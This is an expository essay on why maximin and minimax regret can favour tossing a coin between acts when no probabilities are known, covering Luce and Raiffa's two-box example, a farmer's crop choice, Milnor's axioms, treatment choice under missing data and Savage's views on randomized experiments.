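# Randomizing against nature: Luce and Raiffa on mixed acts under ignorance

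## Luce and Raiffa's question about mixing acts against nature

*Games and Decisions* (1957), by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, is an introduction to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its thirteenth chapter covers a related problem, in which only one person chooses and the result depends on which of several possible states of the world is the true one. The person can list the states but has no probabilities for them. Two of the best-known rules for such cases, maximin and minimax regret, sometimes rank a coin toss between two options above either option taken outright. Game theory has an accepted reason for tossing coins, but it is much less clear why anyone should toss one when the only unknown is a state of the world, such as the weather or the condition of an egg.

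The book grew out of Columbia University's Behavioral Models Project, whose members were to write expository pieces on mathematical models of behaviour. Luce (1988) recalled that Raiffa chose two-person games and statistical decision theory, while he took games with more players, and that late in 1953 they realized their game-theory essays belonged in one book. Luce thought the result was far easier to understand than the monographs it drew on, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's on games and Abraham Wald's on statistical decisions. The book stayed in print until 1986, and Luce believed it was the basic primer in the subject for at least two decades. This may partly explain why a small example from page 279 still appears in research papers nearly sixty years later.

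### Acts, states and utilities

Luce and Raiffa (2012), in *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, the online edition of a 1988 reprint of the chapter, first distinguish the new problem from the games of the earlier chapters. A player in a game is uncertain only about what the other players will do. Game theory reduces that uncertainty by assuming that the player knows what the others want and that they will act to get it. In the new problem, the chooser faces a list of acts whose merits depend on which "state of nature" holds, and a state of nature has no wants that the chooser could use to predict it. The problem arose mostly among statisticians, who met it when drawing inferences from experimental data.

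Bullock and Logan (1969), in *A Model for Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, classify decisions in the usual way. Under certainty, each act leads to one known outcome. Under risk, an act can lead to several outcomes with known probabilities, as a bet at roulette does. Under uncertainty, the chooser does not know the probabilities. They also cite page 13 of *Games and Decisions* for a fourth class, which combines risk and uncertainty. Many authors use "uncertainty" for everything short of certainty, so "ignorance" is a clearer name for the case without probabilities. Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* has a section on "Randomized Acts" in its chapter on "Decisions under Ignorance".

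The statistician L. J. Savage published an example of such a decision in 1954. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg, which may be rotten, beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) reproduce Savage's table of consequences in *Mixed extensions of decision problems under uncertainty*, their study of Luce and Raiffa's framework. The bracketed numbers below are utilities added to illustrate how the rules work.

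| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet (10) | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (8) | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (5) |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (6) | Five-egg omelet (7) |

Each row is an act, each column is a state of nature, and each cell shows what the cook gets from that act in that state. To assign numbers to these outcomes, Luce and Raiffa assume (p. 276, as reported by Battigalli and colleagues) that the chooser has consistent preferences among the outcomes and among hypothetical lotteries with those outcomes as prizes, so that a utility function can summarize them. If the full omelet is 10 and the ruined bowl is 0, then the 7 for a plain five-egg omelet means that the cook finds it exactly as good as a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of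 the full omelet and a 30 per cent chance of the ruined bowl. On this scale, the utility of a lottery with known odds is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities.

That assumption supplies no odds for the egg, and many theorists in the 1950s accepted this limit. In an introduction to Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (2001), the philosopher Isaac Levi recounts that von Neumann and Morgenstern had persuaded many people to maximize expected utility when the odds are given. Many authors still doubted that a suitable probability exists for something like a horse race, which has no objective odds.

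Without probabilities for the columns, the cook cannot average across a row. The cook can instead use maximin, a rule that goes back to Wald, and choose the act whose worst result is best. The worst results are 0 for the bowl, 5 for the saucer and 6 for throwing the egg away, so a maximin cook throws it away.

Minimax regret selects the act whose largest regret is smallest. An act's regret in a given state is the utility of the best pure act available in that state minus the utility of the act chosen. If the egg is good, the best result is 10, and the regrets are 0 for the bowl, 2 for the saucer and 4 for throwing it away. If the egg is rotten, the best result is 7, and the regrets are 7, 2 and 0. The largest regrets are therefore 7, 2 and 4, so minimax regret selects the saucer, and the two rules give different answers.

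Two other rules often appear beside them. Leonid Hurwicz's optimism-pessimism rule scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst results, where the weight reflects how optimistic the chooser is. As UMBC's *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* explains, the principle of insufficient reason treats all the states as equally likely, so the chooser picks the act with the highest average payoff.

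### Pure and mixed acts

The cook's three options are pure acts, meaning that the cook simply chooses one of them. A mixed act is a random choice among pure acts with known probabilities. For example, the cook might toss a fair coin, break the egg into the bowl on heads and throw it away on tails. This mixture has an expected utility of (10 + 6)/2 = 8 if the egg is good and (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5 if it is rotten. Nobody should choose it, because using the saucer does just as well with a good egg and better with a rotten one. Mixing can make things worse, so any argument for it has to rest on the utilities in the particular table.

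A mixture in this sense combines two acts only by giving each some probability of being performed, as Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*. The whole egg still goes into either the bowl or the bin. Similarly, an investor who tosses a coin to choose between two companies ends up with a stake in only one, unlike an investor who splits the money between them.

The random device must have objective probabilities, as a fair coin does, and it must be independent of the state. Battigalli and colleagues distinguish these probabilities from the chooser's beliefs about the states, which may be vague or missing. A coin that landed heads exactly when the egg was good would help the chooser, but Zollman calls such a device "effectively magical" because it would let the chooser act on knowledge that the problem has ruled out.

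Mixed acts are common in statistics, where they are called randomized decision rules. Zollman's example is a medical trial in which a coin toss assigns each patient to the current treatment or an experimental one. The experimenter could instead have chosen a treatment for each patient. Because neither the disease nor the drug is a strategic opponent, the trial has the same structure as the cook's coin toss.

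### The table on page 279

The example in *Games and Decisions* that raises the question most sharply has two acts and two states.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 0 |

For example, a prize is in one of two closed boxes, and the chooser may open only one. In state 1 the prize is in the left box, and in state 2 it is in the right. Act 1 is to open the right box, and act 2 is to open the left.

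Each pure act has a worst result of 0, so maximin does not favor either one. Suppose a fair coin selects the box, with heads for the right and tails for the left. If the prize is on the left, heads yields a utility of 0 and tails yields 1, for an average of 1/2. If the prize is on the right, the two utilities are swapped and the average is still 1/2. According to Battigalli and colleagues' account of the page, Luce and Raiffa observe that the even mixture guarantees an expected utility of 1/2 in either state, while each pure act guarantees only 0. A maximin chooser who scores the mixture by these averages will therefore prefer the coin to either box. Minimizing the maximum regret also favors the coin, because each pure act risks a regret of 1, while the mixture has an expected regret of 1/2 in both states.

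The mixed act guarantees an expected utility of 1/2, but the person who tosses the coin still ends up with either the prize or nothing, and no outcome in the table is worth 1/2. The advantage of tossing the coin is that it gives a known chance of winning, exactly one half wherever the prize is, while someone who simply opens the right-hand box has no idea how likely the prize is to be there. Because the utility scale values a lottery with known odds at its average utility, the coin toss counts as 1/2 in each column, and maximin treats it like a pure act that yields 1/2 for certain.

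### An opponent and nature

Suppose that a rival hid the prize and keeps it if the chooser opens the wrong box. If the chooser habitually opens the right-hand box, a rival who has noticed will put the prize in the left-hand one. Switching to the left-hand box helps only until the rival expects the switch. No pair of pure choices is stable, because one of the two players would always rather have done the opposite. If the chooser tosses a fair coin to pick a box, the rival cannot push the chooser's expected utility below 1/2. This holds even if the rival knows about the toss and its exact odds, provided the rival cannot predict how the coin will land.

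Now suppose that the prize fell into one of the boxes by accident. Nobody studied the chooser's habits beforehand, and nobody gains if the chooser loses. Someone who has announced for years that they always open the right-hand box is no worse off than someone who kept quiet, because the announcement had no effect on where the prize fell. The payoff table is the same as before, but the reason for tossing the coin is gone.

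The usual phrase for such problems, "games against nature", makes this easy to miss, and Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, called it "rather unfortunate". Treating nature as a player is still useful mathematically, since one can give a fictitious player called Nature the negative of the chooser's utilities and solve the result as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. According to Battigalli and colleagues, Luce and Raiffa discuss this device on the same page 279, where nature's opposed payoff is best seen as purely formal. The same arithmetic applies, but nature, unlike an opponent in such a game, has no motive to reduce the chooser's utility.

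A real opponent's hostility is evidence about which column is likely to come up once the opponent has guessed the row, and Luce and Raiffa credit this kind of knowledge with reducing uncertainty in games. Merely supposing that nature is hostile provides no such evidence. A cautious person might still think it wise to plan for the worst column, as though nature were hostile, but would have to defend that policy on other grounds.

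The guarantee itself is the best candidate for such grounds. Battigalli and colleagues take the page 279 example to show that randomization may hedge uncertainty, because the chooser's prospects no longer depend on the unknown state. But on Zollman's account of mixing, a person who picks a mixed act chooses to be less certain about their own conduct than they could have been. With the boxes, the chooser gives up knowing which box they will open and gets a known chance of the prize. Somebody who cares about having known odds, or about the worst state, may find that exchange worthwhile, but the coin offers nothing to somebody who cares about neither.

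Battigalli and colleagues take two points from page 279: a calculation and a warning about how to read it. Neither is a recommendation to toss the coin. This fits Luce's description of the book as a survey of the main ideas as of 1956, weaknesses included. Raiffa's own views were changing. In *Decision Analysis*, a personal history from 2002, he credits a 1954 paper by Herman Chernoff with helping to convert him to the subjectivist school, which holds that a rational person has degrees of belief about the states even where no objective odds exist. For a subjectivist, the columns of the table always have probabilities. In 1961 Raiffa returned to the same fifty-fifty toss in reply to Daniel Ellsberg, who had argued that reasonable people may prefer known odds to unknown ones.

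## Why maximin and minimax regret can favour a mixed act

In the two-box table on page 279 of *Games and Decisions*, maximin and minimax regret both rank tossing a fair coin to choose a box above picking either box outright. They give the same ranking because the table is symmetrical, but can differ when a table is lopsided. Suppose a farmer must sow a whole field with one crop and has no idea how likely a wet summer is. Crop A1 thrives in a wet summer and fails in a dry one, while crop A2 gives a modest harvest either way.

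| | Utility if wet | Utility if dry | Regret if wet | Regret if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

A maximin farmer compares the worst results of A1 and A2, which are 0 and 2, and sows A2. Randomizing would not help. If the farmer chooses A1 with probability p, the expected utility is 3 + 7p in a wet summer and 2 − 2p in a dry one. The dry figure is always lower and falls as p grows, so the best p is zero.

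A farmer who minimizes the largest regret starts from the other crop, because A1 risks a regret of only 2 and A2 risks 7. Randomizing does help here. The mixture's expected regret is 7(1 − p) in a wet summer and 2p in a dry one. Raising p lowers the wet-summer regret and raises the dry-summer regret, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 7/9. Both are then 14/9, or about 1.56, which is less than the 2 risked by planting A1 alone.

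This calculation uses no probabilities for the weather. Whether the summer is wet or dry, a farmer who is committed to sowing the selected crop falls short of the best crop for that summer by 14/9 on average. Sowing either crop outright gives a larger shortfall in one of the two kinds of summer. Compared with A1, however, the mixture gives up 14/9 in a wet summer and gains only 4/9 in a dry one, so a farmer would have to care about the largest regret in particular to prefer it.

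### When a mixture helps

The same steps work for any table with two acts and two states where each act is better in one of the states. Suppose the regrets are (0, b) for the first act and (a, 0) for the second, with a and b both positive. If the first act has probability p, the expected regrets are a(1 − p) in the first state and bp in the second. They are equal at p = a/(a + b), where each is ab/(a + b).

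That number is b times a fraction smaller than one, and also a times a fraction smaller than one, so it is less than both a and b. A random choice is therefore best under minimax regret in every such table. The weight on each act is proportional to the regret that the other act risks. A1 gets a weight of 7/9 because sowing A2 could lead to a regret of 7.

Mixing helps less often under maximin than under minimax regret. In the farmer's table, the payoff of 2 for A2 in a dry summer is a saddle point in pure acts, the lowest payoff in its row and the highest in its column. A2 therefore guarantees at least 2. No crop yields more than 2 in a dry summer, so no mixture of crops can average more than 2 there either. Whenever a payoff table has a saddle point, the pure act in that row already gives the best possible guarantee.

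The page 279 table has no saddle point, since every 0 shares its column with a 1, so tossing a coin to choose the act can raise the guarantee. Whenever a table with two acts and two states has no saddle point, some mixture raises the guarantee. In a larger table without a saddle point, mixing may not help, because a third act may already guarantee as much as the mixture would.

### A third act, and the objection about menus

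Suppose the seed merchant also stocks a crop A3, worth 9 in a wet summer and 1 in a dry one. The best results are still 10 and 2, so A3 has a regret of 1 in each state, lower than the 14/9 of the best mixture of A1 and A2.

No mixture of the three crops has a lower maximum regret than A3. Averaged over the two states, the regrets are 1 for A1, 3.5 for A2 and 1 for A3. Every mixture therefore has an average regret of at least 1, and the larger of its two regrets must be at least as high as that average. Under minimax regret, the farmer sows A3 without randomizing. Mixing was useful only because the original list of acts lacked a compromise like A3. Maximin still selects A2, whose guaranteed payoff remains 2.

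If the merchant stocks only A1 and A3, the best result in a dry summer falls to 1. A1 then has regrets of 0 and 1, and A3 has regrets of 1 and 0. By the formula, choosing between them with a fair coin reduces the largest expected regret to 1/2. Removing A2 therefore changes the farmer's choice from A3 to a coin toss between A1 and A3, even though the farmer did not sow A2 when it was available.

Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because it allows reversals of this kind. In Maskin's restatement (*Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, 1979), one of Chernoff's postulates implies that an act chosen from a long list must still be a best choice from any shorter list that contains it. A3 violates this condition because it is chosen from the full list but is no longer a best choice once A2 is removed.

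A defender of minimax regret can reply that regret measures a shortfall from what was available, so it ought to change when the available options change. This reply is plausible for people who must answer for the options they passed up, and lecture slides from TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010) recommend the rule for elected politicians who may have to justify a decision afterwards. It is less convincing for a farmer who only wants a good harvest.

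L. J. Savage, who proposed the rule in 1951, disliked the word "regret" because it suggests an emotion and because the chooser may never learn which state was true. According to Ellsberg, by 1962 Savage would no longer have defended the rule for individual decisions. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, views the reversals more favourably. He uses this sensitivity to unchosen options to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities apply, from a chooser's behaviour.

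### Milnor's axioms

Arguments about single examples tend to stall, so several theorists in the early 1950s listed general requirements and checked each rule against them. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, was one such study, and Luce and Raiffa discuss the same four rules and many of the same axioms. Three of the axioms bear directly on mixing:

- Convexity: if two acts are equally good, an even mixture of them is no worse than either.
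- Column linearity: adding the same amount to every utility in one column does not change the choice.
- Row adjunction: adding a new act may lead the chooser to pick that act, but not to switch between the old ones.

The table shows which rules satisfy these axioms and a fourth, column duplication, which requires that splitting one state into several with identical payoffs change nothing.

| | Convexity | Column linearity | Row adjunction | Column duplication |
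|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hurwicz, with any optimism | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Maximin satisfies convexity because the mixture's result in each state is the average of two results. If both are at least 2, for example, their average is also at least 2. The same reasoning applies to regrets, with "at most" in place of "at least". Under convexity, a mixture can beat both of its components but need not.

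To test column linearity, suppose the government pays a drought grant worth 10 units of utility whichever crop the farmer has sown. In a dry summer A1 now yields 10 and A2 yields 12. The worst results become 10 for A1 and 3 for A2, so the maximin farmer switches from A2 to A1. The grant also raises the best dry result by 10, so the regrets don't change. Maximin's defenders can rightly say that the grant has removed the danger they were guarding against, but the difference in utility between the crops is unchanged in each kind of summer.

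The choice between A1 and A3 showed that minimax regret violates row adjunction. The principle of insufficient reason satisfies all three listed axioms but violates column duplication. With one wet state and one dry state, it favours A1, whose average is 5 against 2.5 for A2. If the farmer divides "dry" into four degrees of dryness with the same payoffs, the totals become 10 for A1 and 11 for A2, so the principle now favours A2. This example contradicts the TU Delft slides, which list column duplication among the axioms that all the rules obey. Ellsberg also notes the violation.

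Maskin sets out the theorems that explain the pattern. Milnor proved that the principle of insufficient reason is the only rule that has a stable ranking of acts, respects strict dominance, ignores the labels of states and satisfies column linearity. So a rule that satisfies column linearity, row adjunction and those mild conditions behaves as though it assigned probabilities to the states, and a mixture can do no better than its best component. A rule can therefore hardly favour mixing without behaving awkwardly in some other way. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, found conditions on the decision problem under which a repeated version of minimax regret meets eight desired properties, and gave examples to show that the conditions cannot be dropped.

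Maskin also finds it "a bit odd" to assume that preferences obey probabilistic axioms in a theory that rejects probabilities. Without those axioms, utilities give only an order of preference, so averaging them is meaningless. Convexity, column linearity and the claim that a coin is worth 1/2 then become meaningless too.

### Rubin's postulate

Luce and Raiffa add an axiom that they credit to the statistician Herman Rubin. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the farmer keeps the harvest. If the farmer loses the toss, the landlord takes the harvest and pays a sum that depends only on the weather, so the choice of crop makes no difference. Rubin's postulate therefore requires the farmer to sow whatever would be best if keeping the harvest were certain.

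Maximin violates this. If the landlord pays 0 after a wet summer and 20 after a dry one, the expected utilities are 5 and 10 for A1, and 1.5 and 11 for A2. The maximin farmer now sows A1. The regrets are half what they were, so a farmer who minimizes the largest regret has no reason to change.

Rubin's postulate nearly rules out any advantage from mixing. Let M be an even mixture of two acts, decided by a coin toss that gives A on heads and B on tails. M differs from A only on tails, when it gives B instead of A, so by the postulate M is better than A only if B is better than A. By the same reasoning, M is better than B only if A is better than B. A and B cannot each be better than the other, so M cannot be better than both.

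The argument assumes that the comparison of A with B stays the same whatever other acts are available. Luce and Raiffa's seventh axiom supplies this assumption by requiring that adding new acts never turns a non-optimal act into an optimal one. Minimax regret avoids the conclusion because it violates that axiom, as it did when adding A2 made A3 the best choice. Maximin satisfies the seventh axiom but violates Rubin's. Anyone who defends mixing therefore has to give up one of these two axioms, depending on which rule they use.

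By Ellsberg's account, Luce and Raiffa considered the matter unsettled. They called Rubin's postulate "perfectly reasonable" but also the "weakest link in the argument". They spent two pages on three objections to it and concluded that their first eleven axioms could not all hold. Raiffa later adopted the postulate as a basic axiom.

### An optimistic chooser

Maximin can favour tossing a coin to choose between acts because it ranks acts by their worst case. Hurwicz's rule shows what happens as this caution is relaxed. The rule gives weight α to an act's best result, and it is the same as maximin when α = 0. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* traces the rule to a short discussion paper of February 1951.

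In the table on page 279, opening either box outright scores α, while tossing a fair coin to choose scores 1/2. Anyone with α above 1/2 therefore prefers opening a box to tossing the coin, because with the coin, no state makes winning certain. For them a biased coin is also worse than opening a box outright, since the score rises steadily as the bias moves towards either box.

In other tables, even a little optimism can be enough to reject the coin. Suppose the prize may also be in a third box that the chooser is not allowed to open. The worst result is then 0 with or without the coin, but the coin halves the best result, so it scores α/2 against α for either permitted box. Any α above zero therefore rules out mixing. Ellsberg makes the same calculation for bets on the colour of a ball, and points out that minimax regret still favours the coin there because it halves the largest regret.

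### Choosing treatments for a population

Economists and statisticians have used these mixtures most in problems where a planner must choose between two treatments on incomplete evidence. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye 2007) considers a planner whose study covers only part of the target population, perhaps because only volunteers took part. People outside the study may respond quite differently, and even an infinitely large sample of volunteers would not show how.

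The economist Charles Manski had found a rule for cases where the success rates among the observable people are known, and it follows from the regret formula above. Suppose the study represents half the population, and in that half 60 per cent recover with a new drug and 40 per cent with the old one. That 20-point advantage adds 10 percentage points to the overall recovery rate. In the other half, the new drug might help everybody or harm everybody, so it could raise or lower the overall rate by up to 50 points. Overall, the new drug could be up to 60 points better or up to 40 points worse.

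Withholding the new drug risks a regret of 60 points, and giving it to everyone risks 40. The formula assigns the drug a weight of 60/(60 + 40), or 60 per cent, which reduces the largest expected regret to 24 points.

The planner could carry this out by tossing one biased coin for the whole population or by giving the new drug to a random 60 per cent of patients and the old drug to the rest. The expected regret is the same. But a single toss gives everybody the same drug, so the actual shortfall may be the full 60 points, whereas splitting a large population keeps the actual shortfall close to 24 points at worst. The split is much easier to defend than the farmer's coin, but it is available only because there are many patients.

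Stoye's own contribution deals with small samples. One rule gives everyone whichever treatment did better in the study, as though no data were missing. Another applies Manski's split to the sample averages. Stoye proves that the planner can minimize the largest regret by tossing a biased coin between these two rules. The planner always uses the split if the study represents half the population or less, and always uses the first rule if very little data is missing for the given sample size. When any data are missing, observations beyond some finite sample size do not reduce the largest regret further.

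Later work suggests that the case for randomizing extends beyond one model. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) finds that when the evidence leaves the sign of a treatment's effect uncertain enough, every minimax-regret rule randomizes, and it acknowledges that this may be controversial. According to the survey *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), there are often many optimal rules, and one proposal is to use the one that randomizes for the smallest set of possible data.

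Minimax regret sometimes gives no guidance. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples when a quantile is the object of interest* (2026) shows that if a planner cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the mean, every treatment rule minimizes the largest regret under common sampling schemes.

Formulas for the minimax regret rule exist only in special cases, so Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, compute it by simulating a game against nature. In each round, the policymaker chooses the best reply to nature's past choices, and nature chooses the state that causes the most regret given the policymaker's past choices. With 300 observations per treatment, there are about 10 to the power 13,637 symmetric rules. After 2,000 rounds and 51 minutes on a desktop computer, the program found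 a rule whose largest regret, about 0.0069, matches the known optimum. Apart from ties, the policymaker's reply in each round is a pure rule that picks the treatment with the higher expected outcome. The randomized rule appears only when the program averages those replies over all the rounds.

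## Why expected-utility theorists say the coin is never needed

The policymaker in Guggenberger and Huang's simulation did not need to randomize within a single round, because nature's past choices provided probabilities for the states. Expected-utility theorists think any rational chooser is in much the same position, because someone with degrees of belief about the states cannot improve the choice by tossing a coin.

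Someone who assigns probabilities to the table's columns can average along each row to get the expected utility of each pure act. A mixed act gives each pure act a known chance, so its expected utility is the average of theirs, weighted by those chances. An average cannot be larger than every number that goes into it, so at least one pure act is at least as good as the mixture. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of his 1954 book, Savage (1972) gives this as the reason mixed acts offer no advantage to someone with personal probabilities.

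In the farmer's choice between A1 (10 if wet, 0 if dry) and A2 (3 if wet, 2 if dry), the minimax-regret mixture chooses A1 with probability 7/9. If the farmer thinks wet and dry summers are equally likely, A1 is worth 5 and the mixture only about 4.44, because the toss brings a two-in-nine chance of sowing the worse crop. If the farmer thinks a wet summer has a one-in-ten chance, A1 is worth 1, A2 2.1 and the mixture about 1.24.

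Icard (2019) states in *Why Be Random?* that, in general, a mixture can beat all of its parts only if the chooser sometimes values a mixture above the average value of its parts. Under expected utility, a mixture's value is always exactly that average. Under maximin it can be higher, as it is with the two boxes.

### The prior that makes the farmer indifferent

Let q be the farmer's probability of a wet summer. A1 is worth 10q and A2 is worth 2 + q. The two are equal when q = 2/9, and every mixture of them is then also worth 20/9, or about 2.22. A farmer with these beliefs may toss a coin but gains nothing by it, and has no reason to prefer a weight of 7/9 to any other.

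This is also the least favourable prior for regret, meaning that it makes the farmer's smallest attainable expected regret as large as possible. The expected regret is 2(1 − q) for A1 and 7q for A2. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, which happens at q = 2/9, where both are 14/9. The best mixture guarantees a regret of no more than 14/9. No mixture can guarantee less, because at q = 2/9 every mixture has an expected regret of 14/9, and the larger of its regrets in the two states cannot be below that average.

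The figure of 2/9 comes entirely from the payoffs and is not an opinion about the weather. If A1 yielded 20 in a wet summer instead of 10, the least favourable probability of a wet summer would fall to 2/19, even with the same climate. For maximin, the least favourable prior in the original table assigns a wet summer probability zero. The maximin farmer therefore sows A2, just as somebody certain of a dry summer would.

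### Choosing without probabilities

The obvious reply is that the averaging argument requires probabilities, which decision under ignorance excludes. A farmer with no value for q cannot compute the averages, so the argument does not apply.

Expected-utility theorists can answer that the probabilities follow from consistency. Savage credits Chernoff with observing that a rule amounts to a fixed ranking of acts if changing the available acts never reverses its preference between two of them. If that ranking also obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires comparing two acts only by the states where their results differ, it practically defines a set of personal probabilities. Anyone who claims to have no such probabilities must therefore give up either the fixed ranking, as in minimax regret, or the sure-thing principle, as in maximin. Whether this refutes the claim depends on how firmly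 one holds to both requirements.

Savage also gives the example of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret recommends tossing a fair coin to decide whether to accept. Savage expected his readers of 1954 to think that betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment, even though no objective odds existed. The example shows that people described as ignorant often know something relevant, but it doesn't help somebody who really has no idea.

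Savage was more open to mixed acts than the averaging argument might suggest. In 1954 he granted that an "aura of vagueness" surrounds many judgments of probability. A person might doubt their own estimate that some act has a low expected loss, yet be quite sure that a mixed act's loss cannot exceed a known limit. Savage thought this could justify the mixed act if the limit was small compared with what other serious options risked. The farmer's problem hardly qualifies, since mixing lowers the largest regret only from 2 to 14/9. In his 1971 preface to the new edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

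### After the coin lands

Even a farmer who assigns no probabilities to the weather faces a difficulty once the device has selected a crop. The farmer has learned nothing about the weather and still has both kinds of seed. If the device selects A1, the largest regret from sowing it is now 2, not 14/9. If it selects A2, the largest regret is 7, and the farmer would rather have sown A1 outright. In either case, minimax regret applied again to the same two crops recommends another toss, so a farmer who kept following the rule would never sow anything.

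Zollman's version of the objection applies to any theory on which a person can strictly prefer a mixture to one of the acts in it. When the device selects that act, the person is worse off by their own standards. They would rather not have seen the result and would like to toss again. Expected-utility maximizers avoid this problem because they toss only when they are indifferent between the acts. At q = 2/9, for example, the farmer's crop is worth 20/9 both before and after the toss.

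One reply is that the farmer could commit in advance by setting up a machine that reads the device and sows the selected crop before anybody can interfere. This prevents the second toss, so the farmer can have the mixture's guarantee. But a farmer who can still change the seed cannot get that guarantee just by deciding to toss, so the list of available acts should include the mixture only when the farmer can commit.

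Delegating the coin toss is less effective than it looks. Zollman describes a traveller choosing between a short and a long layover who knows only that the chance of delay is between 20 and 70 per cent. The traveller judges each booking by its lowest expected utility over that range, and for some utilities a coin toss scores better than either booking. A friend tosses the coin, books the short layover and reports the result. The traveller cannot toss again but ranks this booking below the toss, so they still want to reconsider and would have been happier not hearing the result.

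Defenders of mixing can instead apply the rule once, to whole plans, before the toss. Sowing A1 after the device selects it is then a step in the best plan, and the farmer has no new choice to make. This is consistent, but it makes the rightness of an act depend on how it was chosen. Suppose two neighbours have identical fields and seed, know equally little about the coming summer, and are both about to sow A1, one because of a coin toss and the other because he simply picked it. On this view only the first is acting correctly, although their harvests will be the same in every kind of summer. A statistician who publishes a procedure for others to use has good reason to judge the plan as a whole, but it is harder to see why a farmer with one field should care about a toss that is already over.

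### Randomized experiments

Many scientists regard randomized trials as the best evidence about what a treatment does, but the averaging argument seems to imply that the randomization is unnecessary. In 1954 Savage wrote that the importance of randomization in applied statistics could "scarcely be exaggerated". In a footnote to the later edition he said he would now express himself very differently, and referred readers to a talk he had given in London in 1959. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) records the talk and the discussion that followed. Savage told the meeting that "an ideal subjectivist would not need randomization at all", because such a person would choose the layout they expected to be most informative.

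In an example from Icard, an experimenter must assign four people to two groups of two, and is certain that only one personal attribute could affect the outcome. Two of the four people have it. The best design puts one of them in each group, which the experimenter can do in four ways. A random split has six possible results, and in two of them both people with the attribute land in the same group, so the experimenter cannot separate the attribute's effect from the treatment's. Tossing a coin to choose among the four balanced designs is no better or worse than simply picking one.

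Savage thought randomization was needed because actual people are vague about their probabilities and tempted to deceive themselves, and because an experiment usually concerns more than one person. The statistician D. R. Cox similarly argued at the meeting that an experimenter might use detailed private knowledge to design a very precise experiment without randomizing, but that people without that knowledge could not rule out a large systematic error.

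These are good reasons to randomize, but convincing others and guarding against one's own bias do not concern ignorance about nature. A regulator may suspect that a company gave its drug to the healthier patients. A doctor may choose healthier patients for the drug without noticing. In both cases randomization protects against what a person might do, much as it protects the chooser from a rival who hides the prize. Icard draws on a distinction between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. When an experiment is meant to prove something to a third party who will inspect its design, the choice of design can affect the verdict, but the averaging argument assumes that choosing an act does not affect the state.

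Savage's account also explains why statisticians randomize the design of an experiment but seldom its analysis. Readers cannot each rerun the experiment with the layout they prefer, so they may need a random compromise on the design. They don't need one on the analysis, because each reader can analyse the published data as they think best.

One argument for randomized trials does concern nature. R. A. Fisher, who did the most to establish them, held that the uncontrolled causes that might affect a result are too many to list. Random assignment tends to balance even the causes nobody has thought of, and does so more reliably with more participants.

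Savage had doubts about randomizing because the experimenter can see the layout once chance has produced it. Some field trials use a Latin square, a grid in which every treatment appears once in each row and column. In 1952 Savage asked Fisher what he would do if he drew one at random and got a very regular square, known as a Knut Vik square. Fisher thought he would draw again, which Savage took to show that even Fisher relied on judgment about particular layouts. E. D. van Rest replied that people should randomize over whatever they don't know, and that rejecting a regular square only means recognizing a relevant pattern late.

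Fisher's second draw differs from the farmer's second toss because Fisher's first draw revealed a possible fault in the design. A regular square may line up with a change in soil fertility across the field, so the experimenter draws again and can stop at the first layout without such a fault. The farmer has found no fault in A1 and would want to toss again whatever came up.

Small experiments are a problem for both sides. Savage imagined testing a vitamin on thirty fur-bearing animals that differ in age, colour, weight, variety, temperament and length of hair. Any group of fifteen might contain nearly all the old animals, or nearly all the fat ones, so no assignment, random or chosen, would be very convincing. Cox concluded that randomization is very useful in moderate and large experiments but not much use in a very small single experiment.

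### Coins as compromises

Savage also found a use for mixed acts when people disagree. Two walkers who cannot agree which branch of a fork leads home may toss a coin. His group rule picks the act that minimizes the largest loss any member expects, and the mathematics is the same as for minimax regret. Suppose two partners own the farm, one certain of a wet summer and the other certain of a dry one. If they sow A1 with probability 7/9, each expects to lose 14/9 compared with their favourite crop.

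Neither partner considers themselves ignorant, so this is a reason to randomize between opinions. It also changes the commitment problem, because the partner who wants to back out after the toss has made a promise to the other, which the solitary farmer has not. Savage saw a serious objection to the rule when the members of a group were never consulted, since people cannot be expected to honour disappointing contracts that they might have made but didn't.

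### Limited memory

Icard's own argument for randomizing applies even to someone with good probabilities. Suppose a driver will pass 35 stop signs on empty roads, each with a 10 per cent chance of a hidden patrol officer. A ticket lowers the driver's utility by 20 units. Stopping wears out the car at an increasing rate, so stopping K times lowers utility by a total of 1.1 to the power K. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip any three, for an expected loss of about 27.1 units.

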